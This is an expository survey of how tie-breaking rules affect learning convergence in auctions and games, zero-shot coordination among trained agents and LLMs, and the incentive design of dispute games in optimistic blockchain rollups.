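When the Q-learning bidders in first-price auctions settled on equal bids, a random draw decided who won. An auction's tie-breaking rule can determine whether learners reach an equilibrium. Heymann (2026), in *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, gives an auction where fictitious play does not converge when bidders split ties evenly, and proves that it converges under another rule.

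### An equilibrium that learners leave

Two bidders compete in a first-price auction. Each has a value of 1 with probability 1/3 and a value of 0 otherwise, and neither knows the other's value. They can bid 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. If they bid the same amount, each wins half the time and pays its bid when it wins. A bidder with value 0 bids 0, because it would lose money by winning at any higher price. A bidder with value 1 never bids 0, because 0.1 always earns it more.

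In the only symmetric equilibrium, a high-value bidder bids 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13. Its rival has a high value a third of the time, so the rival bids 0 with probability 26/39 and bids 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities 4/39, 3/39 and 6/39. A bidder beats every lower bid and wins half of the ties.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (26 + 2)/39 | 0.9 × 28/39 = 0.646 |
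| 0.2 | (26 + 4 + 1.5)/39 | 0.8 × 31.5/39 = 0.646 |
| 0.3 | (26 + 4 + 3 + 3)/39 | 0.7 × 36/39 = 0.646 |

All three bids earn 42/65, and a bid of 0 would earn only 1/3, so a high-value bidder can't gain by changing its probabilities.

In Heymann's model, both bidders learn by fictitious play and always have the same plan as each other. The best reply is 0.2 if high-value bidders have mostly bid 0.1, and 0.3 if they have mostly bid 0.2. If they have mostly bid 0.3, it is better to give up on beating them and bid 0.1, which still beats a low-value rival. The learners therefore cycle through these bids. Cycling alone doesn't rule out convergence, because the cycles could shrink until the bid frequencies settled at the equilibrium.

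To find out whether they shrink, Heymann looks at the moment when the learners switch from 0.1 to 0.2. These two bids then earn the same. Let $s$ be 60 times the amount by which they beat 0.3, so that $s=0$ at the equilibrium. When the learners next make the same switch, one full cycle later, the new value is

$$P(s)=\frac{12s}{9s+2}.$$

The equilibrium is unstable because this return map has slope 6 at $s=0$, so learners that start slightly away from the equilibrium are about six times as far away after one cycle. Starting from 0.01, $s$ rises to 0.06, 0.27, 0.74, 1.02 and 1.10, approaching the map's fixed point at 10/9. The slope there is 1/6, so the cycle is stable, and each repetition removes about five sixths of any remaining gap, whether $s$ started above or below 10/9.

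The table follows the learners once they have reached the cycle, counting only the high-value bidder's choices.

| Round | Bids of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 so far | Next bid |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 400, 100, 400 | 0.2 |
| 1,400 | 400, 600, 400 | 0.3 |
| 3,400 | 400, 600, 2,400 | 0.1 |
| 5,400 | 2,400, 600, 2,400 | 0.2 |

By round 5,400 the proportions are the same as at round 900, and the cycle starts again. The new cycle takes six times as long, because more new bids are needed to shift the proportions in a longer history. The learners never stop cycling, and more data doesn't bring them closer to the equilibrium.

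The even split helps explain why. Suppose the rival moves some of its bids from 0.2 to 0.1. In those auctions, an agent that bids 0.1 now wins half the time instead of never, and an agent that bids 0.2 always wins instead of winning half the time. Both bids gain the same number of wins, but a win at 0.1 is cheaper, so 0.1 becomes more attractive relative to 0.2. By the same reasoning, whenever the rival replaces one of the three positive bids with another, the new bid becomes more attractive relative to the old one, so small departures from the equilibrium grow.

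### Giving both bidders nothing

Heymann's alternative gives both bidders a payoff of zero in a tie. If the rival moves some bids from 0.2 to 0.1, an agent that bids 0.1 gains nothing, but an agent that bids 0.2 wins auctions it used to tie. A bid therefore becomes less attractive as the rival uses it more, which pushes the learners back toward equilibrium.

The convergence theorem covers two bidders who draw their values independently from the same finite list and choose from a finite set of bids. With the zero-payoff rule, continuous-time fictitious play always converges to a particular Nash equilibrium of the changed auction. In this idealised version of fictitious play, beliefs change smoothly. The proof starts with the lowest value. Bidders with that value outbid one another until they reach the highest bid below their value. Once they have settled, bidders with the next value face a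 stable environment at the bids that matter to them, and the argument repeats for each higher value.

In the example, high-value bidders end up bidding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities 1/4, 9/28 and 3/7. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires everyone to bid below their value and a bidder with value 0 can't. Raising the low value to 0.05 fixes this, and the low-value bidder still bids 0 and the high-value bidder's payoffs don't change.

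The theorem needs the ban on overbidding because tied bidders lose nothing under the new rule. Suppose both bidders have a value of 1/2 and can bid only 0 or 1. If both always bid 1, they tie and get zero. A bidder who switched to 0 would also get zero, so fictitious play can keep both bidding 1 forever, although either would lose money if the other bid less.

Heymann also limits how far the result can be from an equilibrium of the original auction. Let $q(b)$ be the overall probability that a bidder bids $b$ once learning has converged. With ties split evenly, a bidder with value $v$ can then gain no more by deviating than

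$$\tfrac12\max_{v,b}\,(v-b)\,q(b),$$

where the maximum covers only bids below the bidder's value. This is small if no single bid is common. If no bid has a probability above 2%, for example, nobody can gain more than 1% of the highest value.

A finer set of bids may not make this limit small, because bidders with the lowest value all make the same bid. In the example, two thirds of all bids are 0, so the formula allows a gain of up to 1/3. The actual gain is much smaller, about 0.005. With ties split evenly, a high-value bidder gets about 0.645 from the learned probabilities and could get 0.650 by always bidding 0.3.

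Heymann presents the rule as a way to compute equilibria and accepts that it is hard to justify in a real auction. A seller could apply it by keeping the item after a tie, but in the example about 48% of auctions would then end without a sale, mostly because two low-value bidders always tie at 0. The theorem is therefore more useful to an analyst who wants to predict bids than to a seller choosing a rule. Heymann reports that earlier experiments with Mertikopoulos also converged only with the zero-payoff rule. Some of those experiments used correlated values, which the theorem doesn't cover.

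### Ties between an agent's own actions

An agent also faces a tie when two of its own actions look equally good. Fictitious play requires the agent to choose a best response but doesn't specify which one. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, recounts two results for games with two agents and two actions each. Miyasawa proved in 1961 that fictitious play converges in these games under a particular tie-breaking rule, and Monderer and Sela showed in 1996 that it can fail to converge under a different one.

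Moon's simplest example is an agent with two identical actions. If it always picks the first, the frequencies of the two actions converge to 100% and 0%. If it picks at random, they converge to 50% each. But the agent could also play the second action until that action's share reaches 60%, then play the first until the share falls to 40%, and repeat. The frequencies then never converge, even though every choice is a best response.

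In other games, no tie-breaking rule can make the frequencies settle. The table shows what the row agent wins from the column agent in one such game.

| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The column agent's only equilibrium strategy is Safe. The row agent can play Top with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, because Left and Right are then no better for the column agent than Safe.

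Suppose both agents start without prior beliefs, and Top has earned the row agent slightly more than Bottom so far. While Top's share of past play is between 1/4 and 3/4, the column agent plays Safe. Safe gives the row agent the same payoff from either row, so Top stays ahead and the row agent keeps playing it. When Top's share passes 3/4, the column agent switches to Right, which gives Bottom the higher payoff. Once Bottom is ahead, the row agent plays it until Top's share falls below 1/4, and the process reverses. Tie-breaking can't stop this cycle because the two rows are never tied while Top's share is inside the equilibrium range.

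Moon proves that the same thing happens in every zero-sum game that meets three conditions: neither agent has a strictly dominated action, one agent's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size, and each of those strategies uses every action. That agent's frequencies must also start outside the region, as they do when it has no prior beliefs.

The failure is fairly mild, since the frequencies still approach the set of equilibria. However, an agent that stops learning only when its own behaviour stabilises will never stop learning.

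A designer could solve the problem by changing the payoffs slightly. If the column agent loses 0.26 instead of 0.25 when it plays Safe against Top, the row agent's only equilibrium strategy is to play Top about 74% of the time. Fictitious play always approaches the set of equilibria in a zero-sum game, so the row agent's frequencies now converge to that strategy.

### When an indifferent agent favours the designer

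Contract theory usually breaks ties by assuming that an agent indifferent between two actions takes the one the designer prefers. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time if it makes an effort and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Effort costs it 1, and success is worth 10 to the designer, who pays a bonus $w$ for it. The agent gains from effort if $0.4w$ is more than 1, so at a bonus of 2.5 it is indifferent. At that bonus, the designer gets 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 on average if the agent makes the effort and 3 if it doesn't.

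Without the convention, the designer has no best contract, just as the proposer of a formal contract would have no best offer if indifferent agents refused. Any bonus above 2.5 secures the effort, but so does a slightly smaller one that is still above 2.5. The convention lets the theorist give the limit, 2.5, as the solution.

The convention is partial implementation, because effort is only one of the agent's best responses. A small extra payment makes effort the unique best response. For an agent that can calculate its payoffs, a bonus of 2.6 is enough and costs the designer 0.08 on average.

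An agent that learns by trial and error needs a larger margin. At a bonus of 2.6, effort earns it only 0.04 more on average, and its payoff varies by much more than that between attempts. It would need to try each action about 6,800 times before the expected difference was twice the standard error. At a bonus of 3.5, about 120 tries of each would be enough, but the designer's average payoff would fall from 6 to 5.2. The method for steering no-regret learners involves the same trade-off, since a smaller bonus for obeying allows more disobedience.

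### Conventions between agents trained apart

Sometimes the designer doesn't mind which of several good outcomes the agents choose, as long as they choose the same one. This is difficult if different developers trained the agents separately. Researchers call the problem zero-shot coordination, because the agents have to work together the first time they meet.

Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained with a copy of itself will learn to pull one of the nine. When it is paired with another agent trained separately in the same way, their choices match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Both agents would receive 0.9 if they pulled the tenth lever, the only one they can single out without a prior agreement.

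Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a training method that randomly relabels each agent's actions and observations, using only changes that leave the game itself the same (its symmetries). An agent that relies on "lever 3" then fails most of the time, while the 0.9 lever is unaffected, so agents learn to choose it. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the method swaps the colours of the cards. This improved agents' play with people, but the designer has to know the game's symmetries in advance. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding symmetries is computationally hard, and report competitive results from a method that doesn't need them.

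Other-play can itself leave a tie. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game of two levers and two rounds. The agents get 1 if they pick the same lever and −1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice. In the first round they can only guess. If they don't match, they have to guess again. If they do, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching, and other-play leaves these two options tied.

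Repeating and switching are equally good conventions, each averaging 0.5. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always fail after an initial success and average −0.5. In 320 training runs with other-play, agents learned each convention about half the time, so pairs of agents from separate runs averaged around 0.

Treutlein and colleagues solve this with a shared tie-breaking function. Each developer trains several agents with other-play, scores each one with this function, and keeps the one with the highest score. The function is a neural network with random weights that every developer generates from the same seed. It scores records of play after replacing the names of actions with the order in which they first appeared, so the developers don't have to use the same labels. The table shows the average reward when agents from different developers played together.

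| Training runs per developer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Each developer needs several runs because they can choose the winning convention only if at least one of their runs has learned it. With two runs each, there is a 37.5% chance that exactly one of the two developers has no run that learned it, so the expected average is about 0.13.

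Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with such a function is optimal when developers can share an algorithm but not labels. They argue that this result exposes a flaw in how the problem is defined, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary agreements and a shared random seed is an arbitrary agreement. Only four of the 20 random functions they tried favoured repeating, which they consider the more sensible convention.

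A tie-breaking function also can't select a convention that other-play never learns. In a second game, an extra task distinguishes one agent from the other, and agents trained with other-play use this difference to decide which of them switches levers after a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues consider that choice arbitrary and would prefer both agents to guess again, but other-play doesn't learn to do this because guessing gives a lower reward.

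This objection matters less to a designer who runs a platform, because she can publish a tie-breaking function for everyone to use. Treutlein and colleagues accept tie-breaking as feasible when a central authority can recommend a function.

### Written rules for language models

Language models can read a convention, but they also invent their own. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from Bob. The light could mean either animal, so without an agreement the best plan is to remove the wall, for a net gain of 5 points.

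The models often used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" usually means the first option, the cat, while GPT-5.2 found it natural for "on" to mean the dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw.

Models that wrote programs to play the game often relied on alphabetical order. This works if everyone applies it to the same words in the same way. But some programs put "on" before "off", although "off" comes first alphabetically, and so matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1 and matched "cat" with "off". German would reverse the order of the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). The function used by Treutlein and colleagues avoids this problem because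 it ignores names.

Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same written rule to avoid any plan that depended on an arbitrary convention or an interchangeable role. The models that chose their own moves now consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the rule reduced coordination failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less with models that wrote programs. In games with repeated rounds, it made agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option when they could have used the early rounds to establish a convention.

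A rule that tells agents to avoid ties is therefore weaker than one that breaks them. If the designer could announce that "on" means cat, the agents would earn 10 instead of 5. In another game, based on a video of two Waymo cars that each kept trying to give way, two vehicles meet at a passage wide enough for one. If both choose at random each turn whether to go or wait, it takes two turns on average before exactly one enters, compared with one turn if the designer announces that the vehicle on the left goes first. But the designer has to foresee the situation and define "left" in a way both vehicles will understand, whereas Hayler and colleagues' rule can apply to games that nobody planned for.

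## Dispute rules in blockchain fault proofs

Conventions and tie-breaking rules help agents that want to agree, but agents with opposed interests may also need a rule for deciding which of them is right. Optimistic rollups, a type of blockchain network, use such a rule to protect billions of dollars. The parties to these disputes are usually programs.

### What a rollup claims

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check. Ethereum, one of the largest, can also run programs, but this is expensive because every computer has to repeat the work. A rollup therefore runs its transactions elsewhere and uses Ethereum to keep a record and settle disputes.

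According to Arbitrum, its rollup regularly posts compressed batches of transactions to Ethereum. About once an hour, a participant called a proposer also posts a claim about the result of executing those transactions. Ethereum stores this claim without checking it.

People withdraw money from the rollup to Ethereum based on these claims, so a proposer that got a false one accepted could take other people's money. But the transactions are public and have only one correct result, so anyone who runs them can tell whether a claim is false. The rollup accepts a claim if nobody contests it within about a week.

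### Halving the disagreement

Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* describes the procedure in the OP Stack, the software behind Optimism and many other rollups. Suppose a proposer posts a claim about a computation of 1,048,576 steps, along with a bond that it loses if the claim fails. A challenger that gets a different result posts its own bond and states what it thinks the result was after step 524,288. The dispute then moves to the first half of the computation if the proposer disagrees, or to the second half if it agrees.

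Each further exchange halves the range. Twenty halvings reduce $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ steps to one. Ethereum then executes that step itself to determine which side was right. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one halving.

The real game narrows the dispute to one block of transactions and then to one instruction within that block. Optimism's *Fault proofs reference* gives a standard limit of 73 levels, which is enough to cover about a billion blocks and trillions of instructions. Anyone can join either side. When the game ends, a claim fails if at least one answer to it has survived.

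A proposer that expects challengers to answer every false claim can foresee that it will lose at the last step, so it has no reason to make one. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats by the same reasoning. The deterrent works only if challengers are willing and able to answer.

Each side has a chess clock of 3.5 days, which runs while the other side waits for its move. The clocks are long because an attacker with enough control over Ethereum could decide which blocks the network accepts, and so keep out the defender's moves for days. Berger, Felten and colleagues, in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, study a different attack, in which the attacker bribes the firms that assemble the blocks to leave those moves out. Suppose a defender with a budget of $D$ has to get $N$ moves into $T$ blocks, and offers $D/N$ for each. The attacker wins only if it outbids the defender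 in $T-N+1$ blocks, which costs

$$\frac{T-N+1}{N}\,D.$$

With 60 moves and 50,000 blocks, which is about a week, the attacker needs around 832 times the defender's budget. A defender would need about $12 million to be safe from an attacker with $10 billion. Halving the week would double the amount the defender needs.

### When a challenger takes part

Suppose a challenger has found a false claim. Let $p$ be its chance of winning the dispute, $R$ the reward, $B$ the bond it loses if it fails, $c$ the cost of its moves, and $k$ the interest it gives up while its bond is locked. It gains on average if $pR-(1-p)B-c-k$ is positive, which means

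$$p>\frac{B+c+k}{R+B}.$$

In the OP Stack, bonds rise by about 9.5% per level, from 0.08 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to 60 ETH. If one challenger and one proposer play to the last level, the challenger posts about 361 ETH in total and can win about 330 ETH from the proposer. Two weeks' interest on those bonds at 5% a year is at most 0.7 ETH. Ignoring the cost of its moves, the challenger therefore gains on average if its chance of winning is above about 52%.

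A challenger that has computed the right answer should win almost every time, so having 361 ETH available is the harder condition to meet. OP Labs' *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack’s Fault Proof System* acknowledges that the design doesn't use capital very efficiently. The bonds rise gradually because the deepest moves are the most expensive to answer. If only the last bond were large, an attacker could make cheap false claims one level above the last and force honest players to spend far more.

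Optimism's *Bond Incentives* assumes that the bonds are large enough to also cover the costs of locked capital and of running a challenger program, rather than setting rewards specifically for them.

The formula also leaves out the cost of finding a false claim. If a fraction $f$ of claims are false, checking pays only if $f$ times the gain from a successful challenge exceeds the cost of checking one claim. Bonds that deter fraud lower $f$ and so reduce the incentive to check, but if nobody checks, fraud becomes profitable again.

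Arbitrum cites research on the verifier's dilemma showing that, without a reward for checking, the only equilibrium involves randomisation. People with money on the rollup have a reason to check, but each would rather leave the work to someone else. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that every dispute procedure relies on at least one diligent watcher, and proposes randomly testing whether validators, the participants who check claims, are paying attention.

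### Freeloader claims

A dispute can be resolved correctly and still award the money to the wrong player. In Optimism's example, Alice posts a true claim, and Bob contests it with a correct statement about the midpoint. Alice correctly responds by agreeing with the midpoint and moving the dispute to the second half. Bob then attacks his own statement, which moves the dispute to the first half.

Bob's attack points in the wrong direction, but it counts as a successful answer if nobody counters it. When several answers succeed, the bond goes to whoever made the leftmost one, which covers the earliest part of the computation. Bob's answer is further left than Alice's, so he gets his own bond back. Alice's original claim still stands, but she earns nothing for defending it.

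Optimism has to keep the leftmost rule because some false claims to the right of a true one are impossible to counter, and the rule stops them from collecting rewards. Honest players therefore have to counter freeloader claims as well. This can leave them with a clock that the freeloader's side has nearly run down, so the game guarantees at least three hours for a reply.

In one case this extension was too short. Before some final steps, a player has to submit a large piece of data that others get 24 hours to contest. In *Upgrade Proposal #10*, Mofi reports an auditor's finding that an honest player could run out of time during this process and lose the bonds it had posted against a freeloader, even though the game as a whole would end correctly. The standard extension at that point is now 27 hours.

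### Cheats who collect their own penalty

A large deposit doesn't deter a dishonest proposer who can win it back. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) models a rollup where several challengers can dispute the same block in parallel and the first to finish collects the reward. The reward is a fraction $\alpha$ of the proposer's deposit $D_P$, plus the collateral that the proposer posts for the dispute.

A proposer that secretly controls one of the challengers can let that challenger win first. The proposer then loses only $(1-\alpha)D_P$ plus fees, or just the fees if the winner gets the whole deposit. Lee reports that most rollups pay the winner all or nearly all of the deposit.

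A proposer without a secret ally could auction a guarantee to finish first. The guarantee is worth almost the full reward to each validator, so competition pushes up the bids and the proposer recovers most of its loss. Suppose there are $n$ bidders whose valuations are spread evenly over a range of width $\mu$. The proposer's expected loss is

$$(1-\alpha)D_P+\frac{2\mu}{n+1}.$$

With a deposit of 10 ETH, $\alpha=1$, five bidders and a range of 0.3 ETH, the cheater loses only 0.1 ETH. With eleven bidders, the loss would fall to 0.05 ETH, so more competition between validators makes cheating cheaper.

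Lee assumes that validators join if the winner's gain, $\mu/(n+1)$, exceeds the cost of bidding. This seems too optimistic, because validators don't know in advance whether they will win. In the example with five bidders, the winner gains 0.05 ETH before costs, but each bidder's expected gain is only 0.01 ETH. The auction may therefore attract fewer bidders than Lee predicts.

The rollup still rejects the false claim under both schemes, but honest challengers, who earn little or nothing, may stop checking. A proposer could also use the first scheme to delay withdrawals at almost no cost. Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)* calls this problem self-disputes.

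One remedy Lee suggests is for the rollup to hold the reward until every challenge to the block has finished, then pay it by a fixed rule, such as one that favours prompt challengers. However, a cheat might see an honest challenge waiting to enter a block and submit its own challenge alongside it.

The other remedy is for validators to commit first and reveal later. Each posts a coded version of its decision, which nobody can read until the validator reveals it after the commitment deadline. Cheats then can't copy or pre-empt a challenge, but every validator must pay for two transactions. Others may also infer from a commitment that a validator has found a problem, unless validators commit regularly.

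### The limits of paying one winner

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether a reward can ensure both that no honest challenger loses money on average when it contests a false claim and that the cheating proposer and its allies lose at least a fraction $\eta$ of the deposit.

If only one challenger can win, whether honest challengers can recover what they spend on checking depends on who controls the order of challenges. When the proposer sells first place, its ally can outbid everyone because the money stays within the coalition, so honest challengers always lose what they spent on checking. When the firms that assemble blocks sell first place, competition can push the price up to the full value of winning, which leaves nothing to cover the checking.

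If the order is random, a reward can work, but it must be at least the cost of one proof plus $N$ times the cost of checking, where $N$ is the number of challengers. With 100 challengers, a checking cost of 0.05 ETH and a proof cost of 0.35 ETH, the minimum reward is 5.35 ETH.

These tests are strict because they require every honest challenger to break even. Where the proposer doesn't control the order, some challengers could stay out and leave enough for the rest to break even. Lee and colleagues discuss a weaker goal that requires only one willing challenger, but object that security would then depend on who happened to take part.

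They propose that everyone with a valid challenge should share a fraction $\alpha$ of the deposit equally, while the protocol destroys the rest. If each challenger's total cost is at most $\tilde c$ and the coalition makes up a fraction $\phi$ of the challengers, both goals hold when

$$\frac{N\tilde c}{D_P}\le\alpha\le\min\left\{1,\frac{1-\eta}{\phi}\right\}.$$

In an example with a deposit of 100 ETH, there are 100 challengers, each with total costs of 0.4 ETH, and 40 of them belong to the cheating coalition. A designer who wants the coalition to lose at least 70 ETH can pay out between 40% and 75% of the deposit.

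In Lee and colleagues' formula for this design, the deposit has to be at least $N\tilde c$ because $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, so 300 challengers would need at least 120 ETH. They claim that, under some conditions, the design can admit more honest challengers without a larger deposit, but by their formula, this isn't true in general. Sharing also costs more than paying one winner in random order, because every challenger has to complete a proof. But with sharing, nobody gains much by being first, so it hardly matters who controls the order.

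The model has only one round, whereas real disputes have many. Lee and colleagues argue that the same incentive problems arise at each stage.

### Delay and cost in BoLD

Arbitrum's dispute procedure, BoLD, also narrows a disagreement to a single step, but it sets bonds and rewards differently.

| | OP Stack, standard settings | BoLD on Arbitrum One |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3.5 days on each side's clock, plus extensions | 7 days to contest a claim, and up to 7 more to settle the dispute |
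| Bond to post a claim | Set separately for each rollup | 3,600 ETH |
| Bonds during a dispute | One for every move, up to 60 ETH | 555 ETH and 79 ETH at two levels of detail |
| Money from losing bonds | Goes to the player with the successful answer | Goes to the treasury, with 1% for defenders |

A cheat that disputes its own claim on Arbitrum therefore recovers at most 1% of its bond. On a bond of 3,600 ETH, honest defenders would share a bounty of 36 ETH and get their own bonds back. But *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, says that the organisation governing Arbitrum has to approve the bounty by vote, so defenders can't be sure of it, which weakens their incentive.

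In BoLD, a claim is tied to a version of the rollup's history, not to the account that posted it. If one honest defender goes offline, another can continue from the same point without prior agreement. Defenders can also pool money for the bonds.

Arbitrum chose the large first bond because a dispute delays everyone's withdrawals. In October 2024, the rollup held about $3.4 billion, and a week's delay would have cost its users about $3.3 million at an annual rate of 5%. Arbitrum estimates that attackers would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar that defenders spend. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would require a bond of about a million ETH.

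In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup compares a simplified BoLD with a rival procedure called Dave. Under simplified BoLD, if opening a dispute requires $B$, an attacker with a budget of $T$ can open $T/B$ disputes, each of which costs $P$ to answer. The defender therefore needs at most $(T/B)P+B$. This amount is lowest, at $2\sqrt{TP}$, when $B=\sqrt{TP}$. With $T$ at 3 million ETH and $P$ at 1.3 ETH, the defender then needs about 4,000 ETH.

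Under Dave, the defender's cost grows only with the logarithm of the attacker's budget. However, one false claim can cause a delay of 1.75 days, and eight can cause a delay of five, even if the attacker doesn't block any of the defender's moves. Simplified BoLD adds only a few hours in that situation.

Dave's designers suggested a bond of 3 ETH. Shoup estimates that the delay from one false claim would cost users about 1.4 ETH at ordinary rates of withdrawal, 24 ETH if it delayed a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH, and about 200 ETH if everyone were trying to withdraw. The right bond therefore depends on which of these cases the designer wants to guard against.

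Shoup also considers replacing most of the game with a zero-knowledge proof, a short cryptographic proof that a whole computation is correct. The proposer or a defender would produce one only after a challenge, which he estimates could reduce the cost of defence to below 2 ETH. Lee and colleagues warn that such disputes become a race to submit the first proof, and a cheat can prepare its proof before it posts the false claim.

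### What has happened in operation

Optimism opened its dispute game to everyone in June 2024. The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reports that the foundation restricted the game to approved participants again two months later. Auditors had found several flaws, including one that let an attacker defeat a valid claim with evidence that ran one block too far. Mofi, who proposed fixes that would reopen the game in September, says nobody had exploited the flaws.

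BoLD has been live since February 2025. In a reply to Shoup that year, a commenter posting as Suhyeon said the halving game is "really not happening", but this is one person's remark, not a count of disputes. If disputes are rare, the bonds may be deterring fraud, but potential attackers may also be holding back because they expect people to intervene.

On OP Stack rollups, an official called the Guardian can cancel the result of a dispute game or change which type of game counts. Winners also have to wait for their money, partly so that people can correct a wrong payment. New rollups start with a version of the game that only approved participants can play. Because of these safeguards, a lack of incidents is only weak evidence that the bonds would work well alone.

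Fault proofs provide even less evidence about learning, because an honest challenger program doesn't have to discover that honesty is rewarded. It simply computes the correct result and challenges any claim that differs from it. An agent that learned by trial and error would spend resources checking every claim and almost never find a false one, so it would probably stop checking. The random attention tests could help, because they would reward checking even when there was no fraud.

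### Disputes that no program can settle

The dispute game ends with a step that Ethereum can compute, but many disagreements between AI agents can't be reduced to such a step. If one agent buys a market analysis from another and complains that the work is careless, repeatedly halving the disputed text could narrow the dispute to one paragraph, but someone would still have to judge whether that paragraph is careless.

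In *Agent TCP/IP*, Muttoni and Zhao (2025) propose a system in which AI agents license data and other intellectual property to each other. The agents negotiate terms in a standard format and record the final agreement on a blockchain. The terms can include the governing law and a way to resolve disputes, such as arbitration. Agents can also record their drafts, so neither can later deny what it proposed. These records can show what the agents agreed to, but not whether the work was good enough.

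If an arbitrator sometimes makes mistakes, the reward for a successful complaint can be too large. Suppose the arbitrator is wrong with probability $e$, and an agent that complains pays $c$ and loses a bond $B$ if it fails. Valid complaints are worthwhile and false ones are not if

$$\frac{eB+c}{1-e}<R<\frac{(1-e)B+c}{e}.$$

With a bond of 10, a cost of 1 and an error rate of 20%, the reward must be between 3.75 and 45. At an error rate of 40%, the range narrows to about 8.3 to 17.5, and at 50% it disappears. A rollup has no upper limit on the reward as long as its computation is reliable, because a false challenge then never wins. In the simulated market where traders paid a fee to complain, a public record of trades likewise kept false complaints from winning.

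*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents struggle most in fields without immediate checks, such as law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. An AI arbitrator may therefore be least reliable in the disputes where agents most need one.

Their report for the Australian government also distinguishes three settings, which differ in who could appoint an arbitrator. An organisation that runs all the agents can settle disputes itself. Organisations that share a platform can name an arbitrator in its rules. On the open internet, no central authority can impose one, so agents from different organisations would have to choose an arbitrator before they sign and have some way to enforce its decision.
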